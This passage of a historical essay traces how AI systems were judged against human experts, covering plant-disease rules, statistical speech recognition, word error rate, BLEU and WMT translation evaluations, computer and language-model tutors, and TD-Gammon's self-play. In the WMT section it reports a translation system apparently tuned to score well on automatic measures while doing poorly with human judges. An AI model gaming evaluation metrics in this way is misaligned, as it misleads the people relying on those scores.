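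The two sets of rules were tested on 340 cases. The experts' rules put the correct disease first in 71.8% of them and the learned rules in 97.6%. Counting cases where the correct disease appeared anywhere on the program's list raised the figures to 96.9% and 100%, but the lists named nearly three diseases on average. The result surprised Michalski and Chilausky, according to Ben-David and Mandel, who found very few similar comparisons when they reviewed the question in the 1990s.

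The study showed that the experts' decisions were a better source of rules than their explanations. Slatter cited it as evidence that programs could already improve on human expertise in simple tasks, but the learning program took pathologists' diagnoses as its correct answers, so the study did not show that the program diagnosed plant diseases better than the experts did.

The exact figures are also hard to check. In a letter circulated in *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992), Marion Edwards warned that the public version of the soybean data was not the one used in the study. Edwards had found 144 plants in the public data with stems recorded as both normal and fallen over, and had also tried to apply some of the experts' rules by hand but could not reproduce the published results.

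### Jelinek's statistical method for speech

Speech recognition posed the same problem on a larger scale. Anyone who knows a language can recognise its words, but nobody can explain how in enough detail to write a program. Between 1971 and 1976 ARPA, the US defence research agency, funded several systems that relied on hand-written knowledge about sounds, grammar and meaning. At IBM, a group led by the information theorist Frederick Jelinek instead treated speech as a message sent over a noisy line, an idea from Shannon's theory of communication, and tried to calculate which words were most likely to have produced the sound.

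Let A be the sound and W a possible sequence of words. P(W|A) is the probability that the speaker said W, given the sound A. By a standard rule of probability:

P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

The sound is the same for every candidate, so P(A) doesn't affect the choice. The program looks for the words that maximise P(A|W) × P(W). The acoustic model supplies P(A|W), the probability that someone saying those words would make that sound. The language model supplies P(W), the probability that someone would say those words.

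For example, suppose a recording fits "it took for days" slightly better than "it took four days", with P(A|W) at 0.004 and 0.003 respectively. If people say "it took four days" 20 times as often, the program compares 0.004 × 1 with 0.003 × 20 and chooses "it took four days", which is 15 times as likely.

The IBM group estimated P(W) by counting how often each word followed the previous two in a large collection of text. If "it took" occurs 1,000 times and "four" follows it 20 times, the estimate for "four" is 0.02. Many reasonable sequences never occur in the collection, so the program has to set aside some probability for them. For P(A|W), the group used hidden Markov models, which represent a word as a chain of stages that each tend to produce certain sounds. The group adjusted the probabilities in the chain by training the models on transcribed recordings.

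Xiaochang Li, a historian of speech recognition, describes this work as a break with the aim of simulating human understanding. Li also shows how much effort went into finding enough text to count. Some of it came from testimony that IBM had converted to machine-readable form while defending itself against a US antitrust suit. The program still learned from what people had said and written, but its developers no longer needed anyone to explain how they understood language.

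### Word error rate and shared evaluations

Speech has an advantage over medical advice, which is that the speaker said particular words. If people read aloud from a script, the script gives the ground truth almost exactly. Word error rate compares a system's output with a correct transcript by counting the fewest changes that would turn one into the other:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

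Suppose the speaker says "please send the four boxes to Leeds on Monday" and the system writes "please send for boxes to leads on a Monday". It left out "the", added "a", and replaced "four" with "for" and "Leeds" with "leads". That is four errors in nine words, or 44%. Every error counts equally, although leaving out "the" does no harm and getting "Leeds" wrong could send the boxes to the wrong place.

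The US government made this score the field's main measure of success. In the mid-1980s its defence research agency, by then called DARPA, began a new speech programme. Teams received the same training recordings, and the government's standards agency, now called NIST, scored their systems on new recordings. The linguist Mark Liberman has described this design as a response to John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who compared speech researchers to mad inventors and untrustworthy engineers in 1969. The shared test meant that funders did not have to rely on a team's own account of its progress.

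The shared test also allowed a method to succeed even if nobody thought it described how people listen. Statistical systems did well, and most of the field adopted them. The test had a drawback similar to the one Ensmenger described in chess. In *Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates* (1996), Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan argued that a new idea usually makes a well-tuned system worse at first, so researchers who had to lower the error rate every year would avoid trying one.

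Word error rate became a less reliable way to compare systems with people once systems approached human accuracy on unscripted conversation, because the human error rate depended on how carefully people transcribed. In 2016, Microsoft researchers measured an error rate of 5.9% for professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone calls and reported that their system had matched it. The next year, IBM researchers used a more careful transcription process and measured a human error rate of 5.1%, which was lower than either company's system had achieved at that point. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% later in 2017.

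### BLEU and the return of imitation

Several members of Jelinek's group applied the same method to translation. Their program learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, and needed no grammar rules from linguists. A reviewer of their 1988 conference paper objected that "the crude force of computers is not science."

Measuring success was harder than in speech because a sentence has many good translations. Human judges were slow and expensive, so in 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed an automatic score, BLEU, which measures how closely the output resembles translations by professionals. It calculates what share of the system's single words also appear in a human reference answer, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If those shares are p1 to p4, then:

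BLEU = B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short output, and it equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Without the penalty, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to be correct.

The table scores two translations against the reference "The committee postponed the vote until next week".

| Translation | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
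| The committee postponed the vote until last week | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 0.71 |
| The panel will vote next week instead | 4/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0 |

BLEU gives the first translation a high score despite the wrong date, and gives the second zero even though it keeps the meaning. BLEU's designers knew it was unreliable for single sentences and intended it for whole test sets, preferably with several reference translations. Used that way, it ranked the systems of the time in much the same order as human judges, and developers could run it as often as they liked.

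BLEU still measures agreement with human translators. Developers had stopped copying how translators work, but they now tuned their systems to match translators' wording. Even good translators don't match each other's wording very closely. In the original BLEU paper, a human translator scored only 0.35 against four reference translations and 0.26 against two, and nobody could say what score a perfect translation would get.

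In 2006, Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues described an early failure of BLEU. In a 2005 US government evaluation of translation from Arabic, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. It was a machine translation that English speakers had edited without reading the Arabic. Their edits improved it for readers but did not bring it much closer to the reference translations.

### Systems rated above the human references

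In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that their Chinese–English system had matched professional translators on news. Samuel Läubli and colleagues repeated the comparison and found that judges preferred the human translations when they saw whole documents, but much less strongly when they saw one sentence at a time. Sentences that read well separately can be inconsistent with each other, for instance when a system translates the same name in two ways.

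Later evaluations showed judges longer passages, and in many languages the judges still rated human translations below the best machine translations. The main public comparison is held at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) scored human reference translations alongside the competing systems' output, without assuming the references were correct. For most languages, bilingual annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The references were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16.

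| Languages | Human reference | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |

Different people annotated different languages, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. Some rows are weaker evidence than others. When several annotators scored the same English–Chinese translations, their scores had a correlation of only 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One annotator scored all the Czech to German translations, and another scored all the English to Czech ones. The references came from commercial agencies and had not been checked as a published book would be, so the systems did not necessarily beat the best human translators.

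Counting errors may also favour safe translations over good ones. A researcher with translation experience re-examined 40 documents in Serbian and marked especially natural phrasing as well as mistakes. Such phrasing made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's. The researcher thought the original annotators might have underrated the human translation, but still found Gemini's clearly better overall.

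*REBEAL*, an analysis of several years of WMT annotations, concludes that human references are no longer the best translations and that automatic measures do not detect this (*REBEAL*, 2026). Measures that use no reference can't penalise a system for improving on one, but they have other problems. The automatic ranking for 2025 combined five measures, including language models acting as judges and programs trained to predict human ratings. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in almost every language but did considerably worse with human judges. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this was because its developers had trained it to score well on closely related measures. For Egyptian Arabic, it came first in the automatic ranking, but the annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100. Many systems had produced standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, a mistake that the automatic measures could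 easily miss.

For its next evaluation, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, and to publish no early ranking from automatic scores. Annotators would see three translations at once, which makes differences easier to spot, and BLEU would remain only as a baseline for newer measures. Many language pairs would have no human reference. For others, translators could correct a machine translation, or a computer could choose the reference from existing machine translations. *In the Blind* (2026) describes one set of computer-chosen references, which WMT's annotators scored as if it were another competitor. Across the whole evaluation, annotators marked more than 560,000 errors in the output of 48 systems, so people were by then checking machine translations in detail, much as expert graders check the output of language models.

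Correcting a machine translation is quicker than translating from scratch and may give a better result, but it leaves much of the machine's wording in place. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that a language model judging without reference translations gave machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the model may have given better ranks to translations that closely followed the structure of the original, as machine translations tend to. The rankings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

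## Computer tutors: from imitating teachers to measuring learning, 1970–2026

In the early 1970s, a few researchers began trying to reproduce a private human tutor with AI (Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, 1997, *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*). Most earlier teaching software set drill exercises and marked the answers. The first of the new programs, SCHOLAR, appeared in 1970 and held typed conversations about the geography of South America. It could both ask and answer questions, and it kept track of where it was in the conversation.

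Getting a tutor to keep up a conversation raised hard problems about language, and researchers became more interested in these than in what students learned. They usually judged a tutor by how much of a student's behaviour it could interpret and respond to, though the obvious measure of teaching is what students can do afterwards without the tutor. At two international conferences on the subject in the 1990s, only a quarter of the submitted papers reported any tests with data, and about one in forty compared learning from a program with learning in some other way.

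### Effect size and Bloom's two standard deviations

Education researchers compare results from different tests by converting them to effect sizes:

effect size = (average of tutored group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation of comparison group

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students fall within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose the comparison group averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If the tutored students average 64, the effect size is 0.4, and the average tutored student scores higher than about 66% of the comparison group. For an effect size of 2, the tutored students would have to average 80, which is higher than about 98% of the comparison group's scores.

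The same four-point gain would be an effect size of 0.8 if the comparison group's scores were half as spread out. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues therefore called such figures "virtually meaningless" in *Cognitive Tutors* (1995), except for showing which group did better, and preferred to measure how long students took to reach the same standard. Most researchers still report effect sizes because few studies let students take as long as they need.

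In 1984, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom wrote that students with a private tutor scored two standard deviations higher than students in an ordinary class. Schools could not afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom challenged researchers to find a cheaper method that worked as well. Developers of teaching software still quoted his figure forty years later.

In *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), the education researcher Paul von Hippel traced Bloom's figure to the dissertations of two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. In their three-week experiments, children learned probability or map-making, which they had not studied before. The tutored children scored about two standard deviations higher than the ordinary classes, but they also got feedback and a second quiz whenever they did badly on a quiz, which in Burke's experiment added about an hour of teaching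 a week. Another group, taught in a class, also got feedback and retests, and scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher than the ordinary classes. That leaves roughly 0.9 for the tutoring itself, including the tutors' special training.

The choice of test also made the effect look large. In 1982, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik reviewed 65 studies of tutoring. The effects averaged 0.84 on narrow tests that researchers wrote for their own studies, but only 0.27 on broader standardised tests. In a 2020 review of 96 randomised studies, the average effect was 0.37, and none reached 2. Developers who hoped to match Bloom's figure were therefore trying to reach a result that human tutors almost never achieved.

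### How the Carnegie Mellon tutors followed a student's work

John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began building tutors in 1983, mainly to test Anderson's theory of how people acquire skills. According to the theory, a skill consists largely of production rules, each of which links a goal and a situation to an action. One rule for algebra is:

IF the goal is to find X and the equation has the form aX = b, THEN divide both sides by a.

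MYCIN's medical rules had a similar form, but they held the knowledge that the program needed to give advice. The rules in a Carnegie Mellon tutor describe what the student is supposed to learn. The program has enough of them to solve each exercise by any of the routes its designers expect from a competent student, and it uses them to follow the student's work. This is called model tracing:

1. The student enters a step, such as dividing both sides of 2X = 12 by 2.
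2. The program finds every rule that applies at that point and works out the step each would produce.
3. If the student's step matches one of these, the program accepts it without comment.
4. If there is no match, the program treats the step as an error. Designers can also add rules for common mistakes, such as subtracting 2 from both sides, each with a message explaining what is wrong.

Model tracing deals with one exercise at a time. To decide when a student is ready to move on, the LISP tutor, which taught a programming language of that name, also used knowledge tracing. This keeps a running estimate of the probability that the student knows each rule. Let p be the estimate before a step that needs the rule. A student who knows the rule may still slip, with probability s, and one who doesn't know it may guess correctly, with probability g. After a correct step, the estimate becomes:

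q = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

The student may also have learned the rule from the step. If the chance of that is t, the estimate for the next step is q + (1 − q)t. If p = 0.5, s = 0.1, g = 0.2 and t = 0.1, one correct step raises the estimate to 0.84 and a second to 0.96, while a mistake on the first step lowers it to 0.20. The program keeps setting exercises that need the rule until the estimate passes a threshold such as 0.95.

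### Why the group stopped emulating human tutors

The first results came from a short LISP course in 1984. Students who used the tutor finished the exercises in 30% less time than students who worked without it, and scored one standard deviation higher on the final test. The group then gave students the same exercises with four versions of the program to test which parts of the tutor's behaviour mattered.

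| Version of the LISP tutor | Average score on later tests |
|---|---|
| Comments on each error at once and requires a correction | 55% |
| Marks each error at once but explains it only on request | 55% |
| Gives help or checks for errors only on request | 58% |
| Gives no help, but tells students on request whether their solution works | 43% |

Students learned about the same amount from each version with feedback, although the versions differed a great deal in how closely they supervised the student. Students with immediate feedback were fastest. Those with no feedback took about three times as long and failed to solve a quarter of the exercises. Anderson and colleagues concluded that test scores depended mainly on which exercises a student had solved and understood.

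A human tutor explains mistakes, so the group also tested explanations. LISP students who received them corrected an error at the first attempt 65% of the time, compared with 38% for students who were told only that they were wrong. The advantage had disappeared by the final exam, where students who had received explanations scored 76% and the others 80%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Jean McKendree first got a similar result with the geometry tutor, but found a lasting benefit after rewriting the messages to fit each problem more closely. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the benefit lasted because the geometry students did a fixed number of problems, so better explanations could raise their final level. The LISP students practised until they reached a high level, with or without explanations.

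Another experiment, with the algebra tutor, compared terse messages with longer ones in more natural English. Students did slightly better with the terse ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The designers had been inclined to write long messages to make the tutor seem intelligent, but they found that students saw it as a tool, wanted to get on with the problem and had "no interest in someone else's prose".

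By 1995, the group had "totally abandoned" the idea of emulating a human tutor and saw its programs as places to practise, with useful problems and help available. It kept the production rules, so the programs still copied how a competent student reasons. The experiments are a good reason not to try to make a program behave like a person. They are weaker support for the group's further suggestion that tutors work better when presented as nonhuman tools, because none of them tested that directly.

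### Human and computer tutors compared

Many researchers still assumed that human tutors taught far better than any program. Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, examined one explanation for this, that teaching works better the more finely a tutor can respond. Simple programs react only to a student's final answer. Model-tracing tutors react to each step, and a person can discuss the reasoning within a step. In a talk, VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, reported that the benefit levelled off once a program responded to steps. University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* gives the averages from his review, each compared with no tutoring:

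| Kind of tutoring | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Program that responds to answers | 0.31 |
| Program that responds to steps | 0.76 |
| Human tutor | 0.79 |

The averages come from studies with different subjects and tests, so the gap of 0.03 between people and step-based programs means little. The average for human tutors is less than half of Bloom's figure. If the benefit levels off once a program responds to a student's individual steps, copying human tutors more closely would not have made the programs much better.

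Most of these studies were small. The largest test of a Carnegie Mellon tutor was a trial by John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, published in 2014. They matched 147 schools in seven US states into similar pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to adopt Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a course with textbooks as well as software. In the first year, the course made no detectable difference. In the second year, students at high schools with the new course scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those at the other high schools, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant.

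Earlier evaluations had given some reason to expect smaller effects in ordinary schools. The first algebra tutor had no effect in class, probably because its boxes and diagrams looked nothing like the algebra students had to write on paper. A later geometry tutor helped only the students of a teacher who worked closely with the developers. Those students completed about five of eight proofs, while students who used the tutor with another teacher, or had the same teacher without the tutor, completed about three.

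In 2016, Ryan Baker, who studies data from educational software, argued in *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans* that the field should stop trying to build ever more elaborate tutors. The programs that schools used in large numbers were much simpler than the ones researchers had imagined. Baker wanted software to collect good information about students and pass it to teachers, who would decide what to do. One such program was ASSISTments, which gave students immediate feedback on their homework and showed teachers which questions had caused trouble. In a randomised trial in Maine, published the same year, Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues found that it raised scores on a standardised maths test by 0.18 standard deviations. This was close to Pane's result, although ASSISTments made far less attempt to model students' thinking than the program Pane studied.

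### Language models and expert ratings of teaching

Language models could talk with a student about almost anything in ordinary language, as SCHOLAR's designers had hoped their program would. Developers again began to ask whether a program taught the way a good teacher would. In 2024, Google trained LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model, to follow instructions about teaching. Education experts played students in prepared scenarios. Other experts then compared the conversations and, on average, preferred LearnLM to the model it was based on and to competitors such as GPT-4o.

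Ratings of this kind resemble an agreement score, because a tutor does well if it teaches the way experienced teachers think it should. They are quick to collect, and quicker still when another language model does the rating. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) uses this method to study tutors' behaviour but insists on measuring students' performance as well. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed studies of language-model tutors and found that ratings of teaching were common but evidence of learning was much scarcer, especially evidence that people could apply what they had learned to new problems or remember it later.

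*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) collected both kinds of evidence about the same models. Its 2,383 participants took a 27-question test modelled on the maths or verbal part of the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. They then spent an hour working with one of several language models, working with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Afterwards they took a second test with new questions and no help. Students with an AI tutor gained 6.2 percentage points more than the video watchers, and students with a human tutor gained 7.0 points more, which is nearly two extra correct answers in either case.

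The researchers had decided to call AI and human tutoring equivalent if their results clearly differed by less than about four points. By that standard they were equivalent overall and in maths, but not in the verbal part, where human tutors did somewhat better. The evidence on human tutoring is thinner than the total number of participants suggests, because it came from 140 sessions, most of them linked by shared tutors or repeat students. The maths result also depended on the statistical method. No group practised GRE questions without a tutor, so some of the gain from both kinds of tutoring may have come from practice.

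In a second study, 51 expert tutors compared lesson plans and practice problems that the models had written. They clearly preferred some models, and Anthropic's Opus models did particularly well. But students did not learn much more from the models the experts preferred. Average gains for the 12 AI tutors used in both parts of the exam ranged from 12 to 16 points, and a statistical test found no reliable differences among them. Each model's average was uncertain by more than two points either way, so the study could have missed real differences of a few points. Gemma 4 31B, a small model that cost about seven cents a session, produced gains equivalent to those of the human tutors.

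Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed helped some of the models the experts rated poorly. In maths, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems learned more. This fits the Carnegie Mellon group's view that learning depends mainly on the exercises students solve. But these are only correlations, and they were not statistically significant in the verbal part.

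### Performance with the tool and learning without it

Students can often get through an exercise without learning much. Some users of the Carnegie Mellon tutors kept asking for hints until the program showed them the answer. The designers responded by making progress depend on solving problems without help. Language models make this problem worse because they can produce a whole essay or solution on request.

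Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 as maths tutors in a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, published in 2025. One was an ordinary chat version, and the other gave hints written by teachers and withheld the answers. Compared with practising without AI, the ordinary version raised practice scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while those who had used the hint version scored about the same as students who had never had it. Practice scores alone would have made both versions look successful.

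Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got a more favourable result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. That group scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations) on a test taken immediately afterwards without AI. A week later its lead was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) and no longer quite statistically significant. Rule-breaking on the first test may account for about a fifth of the initial gain, but the researchers found no rule-breaking on the second.

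They also read the chat logs and grouped students by how they used the AI. The table gives each group's difference from students without AI, in standard deviations.

| Use of AI | Essay written with AI available | Essay a week later, without AI | Test a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with it, mostly for explanations | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Both | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Having it do the work | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

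The students who handed the work to the AI submitted by far the best essays but had no advantage a week later. They made up only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people, and students chose how to use the AI, so the figures do not prove that the choice caused the difference. Experiments that steer students towards one use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that did so with the same tool, for example by withholding answers or requiring students to take notes. In four, students steered towards learning scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests.

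Other trials compared AI with good human teaching. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 physics students at Harvard learn one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class that used active exercises. The median gain with the AI tutor was more than twice as large, and students spent less time on the lesson. The instructors had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor to use, so the result doesn't apply to a general chatbot. The trial also covered only two lessons and tested students straight afterwards.

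In an exploratory trial in 2025, the LearnLM team and the British company Eedi had the LearnLM model draft messages to 165 pupils at five schools. Human tutors checked each message before sending it and approved about three-quarters with little or no change. These pupils later solved 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils whose tutors wrote their own messages. The trial was too small to establish that difference firmly, and it tested the model only under close human supervision.

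The largest trial covered whole university courses. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) invited instructors in applied science and maths courses to design AI tools for their own students. The tools included exam practice, coaching through questions and role-play with simulated clients. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term, and compared exam results with those from earlier years. Across about 7,200 students, scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally and 0.32 when each student did. The uncertainty is large, with plausible values for the second figure from 0.06 to 0.59.

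Li and colleagues credit their success to letting instructors design the tools, whereas earlier studies made everyone use the same tool. That is plausible, but no class in the trial used a standard chatbot for comparison, and Contractor and Reyes found gains with a standard chatbot.

The trial also shows why students' opinions are a poor substitute for exams. Students learned more, but course evaluations did not improve. In a separate survey, students who said the AI had improved their experience outnumbered those who said it had made it worse by 16 to 1, though fewer than half of the students in the AI classes responded. Contractor and Reyes similarly found that students who had used AI scored better than the others but did not rate their own knowledge any higher.

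Li and colleagues point out that long, rigorous studies covering many subjects are still scarce. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 experiments other than their own and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. That is similar to the results of the large school trials of older software, and about a tenth of Bloom's figure.

### What test scores leave out

The obvious way to check a teaching aid is to test students without it, just as tournament games test chess players who train with computer programs. Such a test is still a proxy for education, and its results depend on what it covers. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) combines 50 evaluations and reports a median effect of 0.66 standard deviations, but the effects depended heavily on whether researchers used a locally written or a standardised test. A local test may do little more than repeat the tutor's exercises.

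A standardised test can have the opposite fault and miss what a course was meant to teach. In the 1990s, Pittsburgh schools combined a Carnegie Mellon tutor with a new algebra course about practical problems. Corbett and colleagues report that its students did twice as well as students in traditional classes at using tables, graphs and equations together, which was the course's aim. They did 10–15% better on standard exercises, which the course spent less time on. The figures measure different skills, so neither is the true effect, and a school has to decide which skill it cares about more.

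Developers can also aim a tutor too directly at a test. Northcutt and colleagues told their AI tutors that the ultimate goal of the lessons was the student's score on the second test. To prevent gaming, the researchers kept the questions secret and told the tutors not to speculate about them. This stopped the tutors from passing on answers, but it could not stop them from teaching exam technique, which may raise a GRE score without improving the student's maths. The expert reviewers gave credit for lesson plans that included exam technique.

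Most trials also end too soon to show whether the learning lasts. Northcutt and colleagues tested people within hours and argue that models change so quickly that a long study would be out of date before it was finished. This is a problem for anyone choosing between particular models, but it matters less for general questions, such as whether students remember more if they attempt a problem before getting help. The answer probably won't change with each new model, so it would be worth waiting a year for.

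Teachers also have aims that no exam in these trials covered, such as teaching students to work together and persist with hard problems. Anderson and colleagues admitted that they had always measured success by a final test and had not considered what happened to students afterwards. Their geometry tutor taught formal proof at a time when mathematics educators wanted more general reasoning. In the Pittsburgh classrooms, the researchers noticed that students constantly compared progress and helped one another, and came to believe that the tutors would have worked less well otherwise. For later tutors, they asked the city's mathematics teachers to choose the problems that students should learn to solve.

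## Backgammon and Go: learning from self-play, 1989–2017

A computer can play thousands of backgammon games overnight, and every game has a winner, whereas a trial of a tutoring program can take a school year. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, used backgammon to test whether a program plays better after learning from an expert's moves or from the results of its own games.

In backgammon, each player moves 15 checkers around a track of 24 points, in opposite directions, and the first to take them all off the board wins. A player who lands on a single enemy checker "hits" it and sends it back to the start, but two checkers on a point stop the opponent from landing there. Winning before the opponent has taken off any checkers is a gammon and counts double. Players can offer to double the stakes during the game.

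The deep search that worked in chess is impractical in backgammon because there are 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the work by roughly 400. A program must judge positions well without looking far ahead. According to Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, programmers usually worked with experts for years on a formula for scoring positions that mimicked the experts' judgement. He thought this was slow and risky, because backgammon experts had come to reject many beliefs that nearly all of them had held 20 years earlier.

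Tesauro's first successful program, Neurogammon, copied an expert's decisions. It was a neural network, a program whose output depends on thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. It learned from 400 games that Tesauro had played against himself, with his move in each position as the correct answer. He also gave it hand-made features, measurements that experts consider important, such as the strength of a blockade. Neurogammon won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad and played at a strong intermediate level.

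### How TD-Gammon learned

Tesauro's next program, TD-Gammon, learned by self-play. The difficulty was the one Turing had noticed, that a win or a loss doesn't tell the player which moves were responsible. Temporal-difference learning, a method developed by Sutton, gets some information from every turn. The network estimates the likely result of each position. If the estimate rises after the next turn, the earlier one was probably too low, so the program raises it. In symbols:

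w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t

Here w stands for the weights, Y(t) for the estimate at turn t, and α for a small number that sets the size of each change. ∇Y(k) is the direction in which the weights must move to raise the estimate for the position at turn k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches earlier positions.

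Suppose White's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The difference of 0.10 pushes up the estimate for the position just before the change. If λ is 0.7, the push is 0.7 times as strong for the position one turn earlier and 0.49 times as strong for the one before that. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Over many games, real results come to influence the estimates for earlier positions.

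The network began with random weights and played so badly that games lasted hundreds or thousands of turns, compared with 50 to 60 between people. Within a few thousand games, it learned to hit enemy checkers and avoid leaving its own exposed. The best version without hand-made features trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks. It only matched Neurogammon; each program won half the games in a 10,000-game test.

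Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the self-taught network, and it played better than every earlier backgammon program. TD-Gammon 1.0 and all later versions kept these features, so they still used experts' ideas to describe each position, although they learned which moves to make without expert instruction.

### Agreement with the expert and games won

The draw between Neurogammon and the first self-taught network was not a fair test of the two ways of learning, because Neurogammon had features that the other network lacked. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), Tesauro compared identical networks without such features. Some learned from more than 15,000 positions for which an expert had recorded the best move, and the others from self-play. He compared their moves with an expert's in 500 new positions, and had them play each other and Gammontool, a commercial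 program.

| Best network trained on | Agreement with the expert | Games won against Gammontool | Games won against the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert moves | Higher | 59.4% | 45% |
| Self-play | Somewhat lower | 66.2% | 55% |

Each match lasted 10,000 games, so luck with the dice can't explain the difference. Tesauro pointed out that the agreement test favoured the networks trained on expert moves, because they got credit for repeating the expert's habits and mistakes.

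The imitators may also have lost because of their style of play. They built blockades, as the expert did, which often led to complicated positions that they could not handle. An expert knows how to play such positions, but the networks had copied the choice without enough of the skill. The self-taught networks tended to run and attack, and they had plenty of practice in the positions that followed.

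Tesauro found a problem with another obvious measure, the accuracy of a network's estimates. In simple endings, he could calculate the exact chance of winning and compare it with the estimates. Longer training kept making the estimates more accurate, but the choice of moves usually got worse after some tens of thousands of games. He gave an example of how the two can come apart:

| Move | True chance of winning | Network 1's estimate | Network 2's estimate |
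|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.846 | 0.842 | 0.719 |
| B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 0.621 |

Network 1's estimates for both moves are almost exactly right, but it picks B, the worse one, while Network 2 picks A even though its estimates are far off. To choose well, a player only has to rank the moves correctly. TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the difference between a good move and a poor one could be much smaller. It still chose well because the positions it compared were similar, so its errors were also similar and mostly cancelled out.

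### Matches against masters

TD-Gammon played three sets of games against leading players:

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result in points | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Several top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

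Version 2.0 had trained longer and looked one turn further ahead. The results are consistent with steady improvement but can't establish it, because a single gammon at doubled stakes is worth four points. Robertie, a former world champion, trailed throughout the last session until he took the lead in the final game. In 1998, a later version lost a 100-game match to Davis by 8 points, after losing 32 points in one game because of a badly judged double.

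Robertie thought that TD-Gammon 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best players, and would be the favourite in a long session because it never got tired. Kit Woolsey, one of the highest-rated players in the world, analysed dozens of its games and wrote that "its positional judgment is far better than mine", although he could still beat it on technique in some endings. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that, with a short look ahead, TD-Gammon surpassed the best human players, and that at least two other self-taught programs also appeared superhuman.

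### Rollouts and the correction of expert opinion

Backgammon players had long settled arguments about a move by playing the position out many times, and computers made this practical on a large scale. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a 1996 paper by Tesauro and Gregory Galperin, describes this procedure, called a rollout. A program repeatedly plays both sides to the end of the game with different dice. It records 1 point for a normal win, 2 for a gammon and 3 for a backgammon, a rare kind of win, and the corresponding negative scores for losses. The average is an estimate of the position's equity, its expected value in points.

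Suppose 1,000 games produce 420 normal wins, 110 gammon wins, 370 normal losses and 100 gammon losses:

equity = (420 + 2 × 110 − 370 − 2 × 100) / 1,000 = 0.07

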